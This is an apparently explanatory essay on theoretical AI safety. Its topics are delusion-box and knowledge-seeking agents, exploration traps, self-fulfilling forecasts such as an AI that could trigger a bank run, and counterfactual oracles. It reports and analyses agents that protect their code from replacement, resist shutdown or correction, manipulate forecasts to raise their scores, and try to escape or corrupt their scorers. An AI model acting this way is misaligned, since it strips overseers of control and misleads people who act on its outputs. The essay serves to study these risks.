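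Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead. If nobody interferes, it expects 1,000 points. If somebody replaces its code after 100 steps, and from then on only one prediction in ten is right, it gets 100 + 90 = 190 points. Preventing the replacement is worth 810 points, far more than the agent could gain from any ordinary improvement in its predictions.

However, the prediction-seeker can't watch for threats while it is feeding itself zeros, because it has to overwrite everything it observes. A reward-seeking agent avoids this problem because it can falsify only the reward signal. To look out for danger, the prediction-seeker must observe the real world again, and then it makes prediction errors. In the example, it would lose 90 points over 100 steps of watching, which is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 810. But Ring and Orseau suspect that the agent would still find the box very tempting.

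An agent that only wants to look at zeros might be harmless if it were content to be switched off, but it has a strong reason to make itself safe first. Ring and Orseau discuss a goal-seeking agent with a similar conflict and suggest that it might secure a safe place for itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. All three would also suit a prediction-seeker, and the threats would include the people who could rewrite its code.

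The knowledge-seeker has to protect its code too, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions. In the coin example, an agent that lost its code after uncovering one coin would finish at −1/2 instead of −1/8. Ring and Orseau say that the risk of death makes the knowledge-seeker somewhat more timid. But they argue that it can't pursue survival alone, because an agent may survive indefinitely without learning anything. They illustrate this with a related agent that receives 1 whenever its prediction is wrong. This agent must stay intelligent to be surprised, but it must also look for surprises, because intelligence doesn't guarantee a supply of them.

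### Noise and the repair of 2013

Orseau (2011) introduced the knowledge-seeker in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, presenting it as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to define its tasks by giving rewards. He proved that, for a certain class of horizon functions, the agent eventually explores its world as well as possible.

This agent works in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same observations. In such a world, an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in, so looking for surprises is a good way to learn. In a world with real randomness, an agent can know everything and still be surprised. A hundred tosses of a fair coin divide the probability of the history by 2¹⁰⁰, and an agent that wants this probability to be small would count that as an enormous gain. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a detuned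 television, whose static such an agent would watch forever.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed the design by rewarding information gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) cites a 1995 version of this measure by Storck and colleagues.

Three kinds of coin show how much information gain and surprise can differ. Surprise here means the average number of bits of uncertainty about how the coin will land, and information gain means the expected reduction in uncertainty about what kind of coin it is.

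| What the agent knows about the coin | Surprise, first toss | Gain, first toss | Surprise, 100 tosses | Gain, 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 bit | 0 | 100 bits | 0 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It is fair or has two heads, with equal probability | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | about 51 bits | about 1 bit |

An agent that seeks surprise would toss the fair coin forever, while one that seeks information gain would toss the coin with identical sides once, learn whether they are heads or tails, and move on.

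The third coin mixes the two. The agent gives heads a probability of 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the toss. Half a bit of this comes from chance, because the coin has a 50% probability of being fair and a fair coin's toss carries one bit. The remaining 0.31 bits is the expected gain.

In general, the expected gain is

Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ),

where w(ν) is the agent's present belief in hypothesis ν, ξ is its overall forecast after averaging the hypotheses, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one forecast is from another. The sum is zero when all the hypotheses the agent still takes seriously make the same forecast, even if that forecast is 50-50. Disagreement between the hypotheses is what makes an observation worth having.

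Orseau and colleagues show that the repaired agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The prediction-seeker, by contrast, can score perfectly even if it has learned almost nothing about what would happen if it acted differently.

The repair also closes a gap in the argument about the delusion box. If the box had access to a source of real randomness, the original knowledge-seeking agent could use it to generate random observations and count every bit as progress. The repaired agent assigns no value to random observations it generates this way.

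### Experiments in a maze

Aslanides compared the knowledge-seekers in small simulated mazes. The standard maze is a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time the agent is on it, and the rest are walls or empty floor. The agent can move in four directions or stand still. It sees only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall, so it can recognise the dispenser only by receiving a reward. It plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures.

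In one test, Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations from a large set next to the starting position. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring. The agent that sought information gain ignored the noise and explored normally.

A second test had no noise tile. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the share of reachable tiles it visited. He also varied what the agents knew at the start. Some had to learn about every tile separately, while others knew the whole layout except the dispenser's location. The table gives the average share explored, with the standard deviation in brackets.

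| What the agent seeks | Learns about every tile | Lacks only the dispenser's location |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% (0.9) | 77.2% (20.6) |
| Improbable observations, scored as minus their probability | 86.9% (7.8) | 66.2% (27.4) |
| Improbable observations, scored as minus the logarithm of their probability | 72.7% (10.0) | 65.9% (29.6) |

Information gain did best in both conditions, but its lead over the third agent may partly reflect a limitation of the planning method. The method needs to know the highest score an agent might get, and the logarithmic score has no upper limit because an observation can be arbitrarily improbable. Aslanides had to guess a limit, and he thinks this is why the third agent did worse than the second. The gap between 98.8% and 86.9% is therefore the fairer measure of what the repair achieved.

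Scores are lower in the right-hand column because an agent that knows everything except the dispenser's location has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The information-seeker then wandered at random, which took it to a few new tiles. The other two agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only noise left in the maze.

As a result, the two noise-seekers collected more reward on average than an agent designed to collect it, although reward was not part of their objectives. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. The noise-seekers' high reward depended on noise and reward being in the same place, so it was not evidence that they shared the designer's goal.

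*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, shows the reverse case. In one run, an information-seeking agent found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze.

These mazes are tiny, and the agents started with a well-suited model. The experiments confirm that the theory describes the agents correctly in a simple setting, but because the mazes contained no people, they provide no evidence about how a very capable knowledge-seeker would treat anyone.

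### A knowledge-seeker as a general AI

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four agents that behaved as intended. It continued to investigate the real world, while the others ended up manipulating their own inputs and guarding their code. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a machine to make discoveries, since the prediction-seeker would produce a row of zeros instead.

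But a knowledge-seeking agent that behaves as designed can still harm people, because its objective gives no weight to their welfare. Nor does it value facts by how much they matter to anyone. Learning whether a drug is fatal, when the odds are even, is worth one bit, the same as learning which of two equally likely ways a speck of dust has settled. If giving the drug to a healthy person were the quickest way to find out, the agent would have a reason to do it. It would hold back only if the person's death would reduce how much it could learn later. This is a problem for any plan, including xAI's, that relies on an AI's interest in the truth to keep people safe.

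The knowledge-seeker would also resist developers who wanted to switch it off or correct its goal, because either action would reduce what it would know at its horizon. It shares the long-run oracle's reasons to acquire better instruments and faster computers, which would help it rule out hypotheses.

A knowledge-seeking agent might never know enough to stop, even though, like BoMAI, it may have only a finite amount to learn. Some hypotheses are impossible to rule out in advance. *AIXIjs* mentions the theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent's utility doesn't weigh harm to others against the amount of knowledge gained, so the agent would still pursue a tiny gain if no larger one were available.

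The knowledge-seeker isn't obviously safer than the prediction-seeker for people nearby. Once a prediction-seeker has made itself secure, it has little use for the outside world. The knowledge-seeker, as Ring and Orseau put it, "is interested in every part of its environment", which includes people's homes and bodies. Both agents protect themselves, so the comparison depends on whether securing a delusion box or investigating everything would do more damage. The formal model can't be used to determine which, because it includes no people and no limits on resources.

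### The danger of thorough exploration

Investigating everything is also dangerous for the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for reward-seeking agents that explore very thoroughly. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does about as well as anything could from its present position. The result helps explain why Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the boxed agent BoMAI, gave it a human mentor.

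The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to receive almost the maximum reward forever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times and then gives it up.
2. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the true one so far, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. In that environment the agent would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.
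4. If a course of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, and the agent can always return to it, then the agent will eventually be destroyed. With a 1% chance per try, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the plane isn't in control of it.

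AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues consider its willingness to stop exploring reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. A commenter on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggested instead measuring an agent against the best performer in some limited class of strategies.

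Under the theorem, any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. For example, an agent that went on trying everything would eventually flood a city if it kept getting the chance.

The theorem doesn't cover the knowledge-seeker of 2013, which has no reward to optimise. But two of the agents the theorem does cover, BayesExp and Inq, explore in the same way, by choosing the actions from which they expect to learn most. Orseau and colleagues show that the knowledge-seeker avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, the one defence that might set it apart. A curious agent has its own reason to be careful, because it can't learn much more once it is stuck in a trap.

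The defence depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. An agent that has seen nothing to suggest that a certain chemical explodes may find out by mixing it. False beliefs can also make an agent too cautious. Aslanides gave a reward-seeking agent a strong but false belief that the tiles around it were traps, and it stayed in its corner for the whole simulation because it could correct the belief only by risking a step onto one of them.

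A knowledge-seeker would also accept some risk knowingly. Suppose it expects to learn another 100 bits if it survives, and an experiment has a 5% chance of destroying it. The risk reduces its expected learning by about 5 bits, so it would run the experiment if it expected to learn 10 bits that it couldn't get any other way.

A trap in this sense is a situation that impairs the agent's learning. An experiment that poisoned a town's water supply but left the agent's instruments working wouldn't count as one, so the agent's caution protects other people only when harming them would also impair its learning.

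Cohen and colleagues propose that a trusted mentor should do the exploring, as in BoMAI. They tested this with an agent called Mentee in mazes where each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its steps. It scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. A human mentor could avoid harming bystanders and the agent, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that Mentee is safe when it chooses its own actions.

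This solution does not seem to carry over to a pure knowledge-seeker. Mentee can leave exploration to a mentor because it still has reward to collect. A knowledge-seeker only explores, so if a mentor took over its exploration, it would have no decisions left to make.

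## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A knowledge-seeking agent changes the world through its experiments, but a forecaster that runs none can also change it, because people act on forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals cause the bank to fail. The AI can have this effect just by publishing its forecast, as the newspaper wants, without a delusion box or extra hardware.

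Economists worried about this problem long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an influential economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself because it changes the activity it describes. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts a reply by three scholars, who argued that some forecast will equal the outcome it causes, provided the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, with no sudden jumps. Such a forecast, called a fixed point, is accurate once its own effect is counted.

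This problem is now called performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it for machine learning, where putting a model into use can change the data it will face later. A forecast of a bank run tends to fulfil itself, while a forecast of heavy traffic on one road can defeat itself because drivers avoid that road.

People may adapt even to a forecaster with no skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted whether they would take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the prediction was that they would take only that box, and was otherwise empty. In fact, the "AI" gave each participant the same prediction in every round. Over five rounds with 201 people, its accuracy rose from 50.7%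 to 59.2%, mainly because of the group it always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so they may have just learned to take the dollar. The prediction changed their behaviour, but perhaps only because it determined what was in the box.

### The bank-run calculation

Let p be the probability of a run that the newspaper publishes, and f(p) the true probability once readers have reacted. Oesterheld and colleagues use the function

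f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the three fixed points, and the AI could honestly publish any of them. The function is invented, but its shape is plausible. A forecast between 60% and 90% alarms depositors enough to raise the true chance above the forecast, while one between 10% and 60% leaves the true chance below the forecast.

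The table gives the expected score of several forecasts under the quadratic rule.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The last row follows from the earlier formula for the quadratic score. With a forecast of 1 and a true chance of 0.946, the expected score is 0.946² + 0.054² − 2 × 0.054² = 0.892.

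The honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of failure receive the same score, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. The score doesn't reflect that the bank's failure would be a disaster.

The AI's expected score is highest if it forecasts that a run is certain. Publishing that forecast makes a run very likely, but the forecast still overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points. The overstatement lowers the expected score by about 0.006, while the outcome becomes more certain than it would be after either of the better honest forecasts, which adds about 0.078. The net gain is 0.072, so an AI that maximised its expected score would raise the chance of a run from 10% to 94.6%.

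An alarming forecast scores better than a reassuring one here only because of the function's shape. Even a forecast of perfect safety leaves about an 8% chance that the bank closes, whereas an alarming forecast can raise that chance to within 5.4 points of 100%. If readers responded more strongly to reassurance, the AI might earn its best score by keeping the bank open.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty without limit, so the AI would stop short of 100%. Its best forecast would be about 97%, which would make the true chance about 94%.

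### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

The same thing happens in almost every case where a forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the newspaper's AI starts from the honest forecast of 90% and raises it to 91%. The true chance rises to about 90.6%, so the forecast is wrong by about 0.4 points. The quadratic rule's penalty for this error is about 0.00003, while the gain from the more certain outcome is about 0.01, more than 300 times as large.

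For a yes-or-no question, this trick fails in two situations. One is when the honest forecast is exactly 50%, because a small shift in either direction makes the outcome hardly any more certain. The other is when the true chance doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both situations are exceptional. If the readers' reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast will also be a fixed point. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

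If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by less than a percentage point, there is only one fixed point, so the AI can't choose between several. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are still situations like this in which some other forecast scores better than the honest one.

The amount of influence a forecast has on the outcome limits the error. Under the quadratic rule, for a yes-or-no question, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the error can't exceed 5 points. Stronger influence allows much larger errors. If the only honest forecast is 60% and each extra point moves the true chance by half a point, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which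 makes the true chance 80%.

Designers can reduce the error further by choosing a different scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, they can make it as small as they like if they know an upper limit on the forecast's influence. But any rule that does this makes accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI trained this way might become very good at the first and poor at the second. It would also still prefer some fixed points to others, since the rule only ensures that it reports one of them almost accurately.

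Even this remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. For any given amount of influence, there is a minimum error that every proper scoring rule allows in some situations. Most questions people would want to ask a powerful forecaster, such as which of several parties will win an election, have more than two possible answers.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random situations with five outcomes each, under the quadratic rule. The calculation finished in 948 of them. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. Overstating one outcome's probability by about 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives a distance of 0.10. They conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common in this setting. The situations were random and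 the reactions linear, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of errors in real markets or elections.

### Refitting leads to a fixed point, but not to a good one

All of this concerns an AI that chooses the forecast with the highest expected score, counting the forecast's own effect. Ordinary training, by contrast, usually treats outcomes as given. Developers collect outcomes, adjust the model to fit them, deploy it, and repeat the process with new outcomes. If the bank failed, training moves the forecast towards 100%, even if the bank might have survived had the newspaper published something else.

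Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data it has caused would leave it unchanged. In the newspaper's case, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper first publishes 50%, finds that runs then happen 47.6% of the time, publishes 47.6%, and so on. After eleven rounds, its forecast is within one percentage point of 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true chance of a run is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb towards 90%.

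The fixed point at 60% separates these two paths. Near it, a one-point error in the forecast shifts the true chance by about 1.2 points, so each round of refitting moves the forecast further from 60%. Near the fixed points at 10% and 90%, the same error shifts the true chance by only about 0.4 and 0.6 points, so refitting moves the forecast closer to them. The newspaper's final forecast therefore depends only on whether it started above or below 60%. A newspaper that launched its forecaster during a panic could settle into publishing accurate forecasts of runs that the forecasts themselves were causing.

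Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer than one that maximises its score, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't steer towards whichever fixed point suits it. People could also restrict it to questions with a single, desirable fixed point, but to be sure a question qualifies, they would have to know how readers would react to every possible forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes that one can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when they influence events, but that these forecasts aren't always desirable.

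Much of the research on performative prediction aims instead to find the model with the lowest loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can have far larger losses than the best available one, and they develop algorithms that find the best one directly. This makes sense for a company that wants to reduce its losses and is content to influence its customers in the process. For the newspaper's AI, the same aim favours forecasting that a run is certain.

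Refitting can also fail to settle. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about forecasting Covid-19 infections. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, officials impose social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. No forecast is accurate, because the officials' response changes abruptly at 50%. Refitting would alternate forever between forecasting many infections and few. An AI that maximised its quadratic score would forecast 50%, for a score of 0.5, even though it would know that officials were then certain to do nothing and that many infections were certain to follow.

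Boeken and colleagues suggest giving a separate forecast for each response: few infections if officials impose distancing, many if they don't. Both forecasts are accurate whatever the officials decide, because forecasting influences infections only through their decision. But the forecaster now has a new way to gain by lying. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker can choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of a good outcome and one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, she takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, she takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56. The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie, because she never takes the first action and so nobody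 can check that forecast.

### When a trained system would exploit its influence

Even when a manipulative forecast would earn the best score, a trained system may never make one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if exploiting it would improve a system's performance but the system behaves as if the incentive weren't there. An ordinary forecaster's safety depends largely on whether its incentive to manipulate stays hidden. Hudson lists four ways it might not: search over possible answers, selection between models, generalisation from historical data, and training by methods other than the usual gradient updates.

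The most direct way for a forecasting system to use its influence on outcomes is search. It could generate a hundred candidate forecasts, estimate the score each would earn if published, and publish the one with the highest estimate. Developers might build this in, or a system might learn to do something like it internally. Either way, the system would need to model how readers respond to its forecasts and use that model to choose what to publish.

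In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about this possibility, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine to predict anything its customers ask about, and the characters argue over whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story says that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it predicts. If so, a machine has to take account of its own answer in order to predict accurately.

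John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, replied that the machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would treat the world as separate from itself, and he offered $100 to anyone who could explain how such a machine might still go wrong. A machine with no model of itself can't manipulate deliberately, but its forecasts can still affect its later inputs. Suppose the bank forecaster reads the previous day's headlines, and alarming headlines often preceded runs in its training data. If its own alarming forecast made the headlines on Monday, those headlines would raise its forecast on Tuesday, even though nothing in the program represents where they came from.

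If developers train a forecaster only on events that are already over, its answers can't have influenced those events, so training doesn't reward manipulation. But a system that reports what it believes and one that picks whichever answer will score best would give the same answers throughout training, and would diverge only once people started acting on their forecasts. Shah and colleagues' agent, which had learned to follow its partner, failed in much the same way.

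How likely this is remains disputed. In an exchange about the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, its author maintained that a sufficiently capable system trained on fixed data could still work out how to influence events without having practised. A critic objected that the post offered no theorem showing why a predictor would have such an aim. The critic has a point, since being able to manipulate people is not a reason to do so. But training scores can't settle the matter, because a system with this aim would score the same as one without it.

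### Experiments on selection and training

Krueger and colleagues provide most of the experimental evidence on selection between models. In their first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best prediction was zero for both. But whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was exactly zero on the next step. The program could therefore make a bad prediction of the second number to make the first easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary gradient training almost never led it to do this.

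The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. They kept the same performance measure, and each copy still learned only from its present errors, but large populations often ended up making the bad prediction. Copies that happened to make it faced easier problems later, so they scored better and the procedure copied them.

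In the second test, a program chose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned it an extra half point immediately but lost it a full point on the next step. The researchers trained it to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. With population-based training it often cooperated, even when the training replaced weak copies after every step, so looking further ahead can't explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that when copies are selected.

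Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the second test even without selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly compared steady cooperation, which earns zero, with steady defection, which loses half a point each time. Scoring each question separately may therefore not be enough to get per-question accuracy, because the training method can bring the long-run incentive back in even when nothing in the score refers to the future.

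This kind of selection doesn't require a special algorithm. Suppose a company supplies forecasters to twenty newspapers in different towns, and each year it replaces the four lowest-scoring forecasters with copies of the four highest-scoring. If one of them tends to announce that bank runs are certain, it has an average advantage of 0.072 on questions like the one above. On a single question, luck would matter far more than this advantage. Over 1,000 such questions, the advantage would be about three and a half times the typical random variation in the difference between two forecasters' averages, and all twenty newspapers would probably end up with forecasters that have this tendency. LawZero's proposal for Scientist AI addresses this risk by forbidding developers to select models for the effects of their deployed predictions.

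Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefited from its bad prediction. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation in the second test still reached as much as 20%.

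The remedy worked less well in a more realistic setting. The researchers simulated a news service whose program predicts which type of article a user will click and shows that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The program can therefore become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by changing what they like and which users visit. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more quickly. Among programs with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change for the same accuracy, and context swapping did not prevent this.

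The researchers built an effect on users into the simulation, so it was bound to show some change in them. They found that selection made the change larger. Their programs were tiny, had no understanding of users or of their own influence, and came to manipulate users without planning to. These experiments can't show whether a much more capable forecaster would find the same opportunities to manipulate faster, or would reliably avoid them if its training had taught it to report its beliefs.

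Other training methods can reward manipulation directly. In many forms of reinforcement learning, a system tries various answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. If developers trained the newspaper's forecaster this way on live questions, it would try 90% on some days and 100% on others, and 100% would score higher on average. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this kind of training optimizes for the best-scoring forecast, whereas refitting would lead to a fixed point. Using the same method only on questions about past events would avoid the danger, because no answer could change an outcome and honest forecasts would score highest on average.

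Hudson tested what happens when training does reward influence. In a small simulated world, a model forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a decision maker tended to choose the actions with the most favorable forecasts. Hudson set up the training so that each adjustment to the model accounted for how its forecasts affected the choice. The model became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, partly because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit she got from its forecasts stopped growing.

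Hudson partly reversed the manipulation by retraining the models without the reward for influence. They improved faster when training made two different forecasts from the same model compete. Hudson had added that reward on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often developers would create one by accident.

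## Oracles designed to have no stake in the outcome

An AI that forecasts bank runs can gain by exaggerating because its score depends on events that its forecast influences. Two proposals try to remove this gain while rewarding accuracy. One scores an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. The other makes forecasters compete, so that none benefits from a more predictable world.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

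Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the first design, the counterfactual oracle, in 2017. They assumed the worst about the oracle: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one message it could print would persuade someone to release it. If its operators always shut it down before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to print that message, but no reason to print a useful one either. So they score it occasionally. An episode runs as follows:

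1. Someone asks a question whose answer a program can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read what it prints.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare, perhaps one episode in 100.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
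5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits three months, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came to the actual price.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the penalty is the squared error, and a company's shares will probably trade at about £100, with a standard deviation of £10. An honest forecast of £100 then has an expected penalty of 10² = 100. *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, mentions Armstrong's example of an oracle whose forecast of a zero share price bankrupts the company by making investors and customers lose confidence in it. An oracle scored on every answer would have an incentive to give this forecast, because the forecast makes itself true and so has a penalty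 of zero.

A counterfactual oracle would score very badly with this forecast, because in the episodes that are scored, nobody reads it, the company survives, and the expected penalty is 100² + 10² = 10,100. A message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would not help either, because the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects, in which nothing in the actual world affects the oracle's reward.

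This reasoning holds only if the automatic scorer is secure. A critic in the forum discussion pointed out that the oracle might find an answer that corrupts the scorer, and that people couldn't check for this because they have promised not to look at erased answers. A program that only subtracts one number from another offers little to attack compared with one that judges whether two essays are similar, so questions with numerical answers are the safest.

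### When people read the answer

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error in a simulation of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people saw it, each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

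A small neural network trained only on the erased episodes reached zero error in those episodes but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct forecast in an erased episode is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would come true if published is 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a perfect counterfactual oracle's forecasts would be too low by 3.75 on average.

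How much this matters depends on the question. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once someone acts on them. A health ministry deciding whether to respond to an epidemic needs to know how bad things will get if it does nothing, and a counterfactual oracle can tell it. But the ministry also needs to know whether its response will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer that accurately only if the ministry commits to trying the response when the forecast is erased before anyone reads it.

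Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, shows how such a commitment could work. Suppose a funder wants to know which of many research teams to support. It promises that, after an erasure, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. To get a useful answer, the funder must occasionally spend a year's money on teams chosen at random.

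### Other forecasters in the erased world

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators who still want an answer after an erasure not to ask another oracle. If the first oracle expects them to do this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to remove.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The problem also arises if two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about something that concerns them both, such as semiconductor prices, because each oracle ignores its own influence but not the other's.

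Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the fictional company that would have earned 6, and each assumes that people will read only the other's forecast. If one forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8. The first should then forecast 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising until both are 10.5, the fixed point that either oracle would have ignored alone. This is harmless if there is only one fixed point. But if a forecast of rising prices makes prices rise and a forecast of falling prices makes them fall, the oracles could settle on either, and nothing in the design favours the better one.

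One could instead ask the oracle what would happen if it didn't exist. Rubi and Johannes reply that people would then want an oracle and might build one. A world where nobody could build one would avoid this problem, but it would be so unlike ours that the forecasts would often be useless, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world. Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining the oracle replaced by a much simpler program that always gives the same probabilities. The program's forecasts would have some influence, but the oracle couldn't choose them.

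The erased world might also contain a hostile AI. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message people would want to send themselves from a week in the future. The same entrant saw the danger in chaining such messages to reach further ahead. If a hostile AI eventually took over in the world without the oracle's answers, it could write the messages, and an accurate oracle would deliver them to the present. Later comments proposed suspending all oracles after an erasure for the length of time the erased forecast covered. That would break the chain, but a hostile AI that arose within the period of a single forecast could still send a message to the present.

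### Whether training would produce a counterfactual oracle

The design specifies a score, but a trained system may pursue something else. Erasures help with this problem. Most training uses old data, which can differ in recognisable ways from the questions people ask later. Here the random device acts after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't tell which answers will be scored. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* attributes this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If the oracle answers well in erased episodes, it must on average answer equally well in the others.

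However, "on average" allows for rare exceptions. If answers were erased in 1% of episodes, a system that habitually manipulated people would soon receive bad scores. But if a system waited to manipulate people until a single important question, there would be a 99% chance that they would read its answer. Erasing half of all answers would reduce that chance to 50%, but people would lose half the answers.

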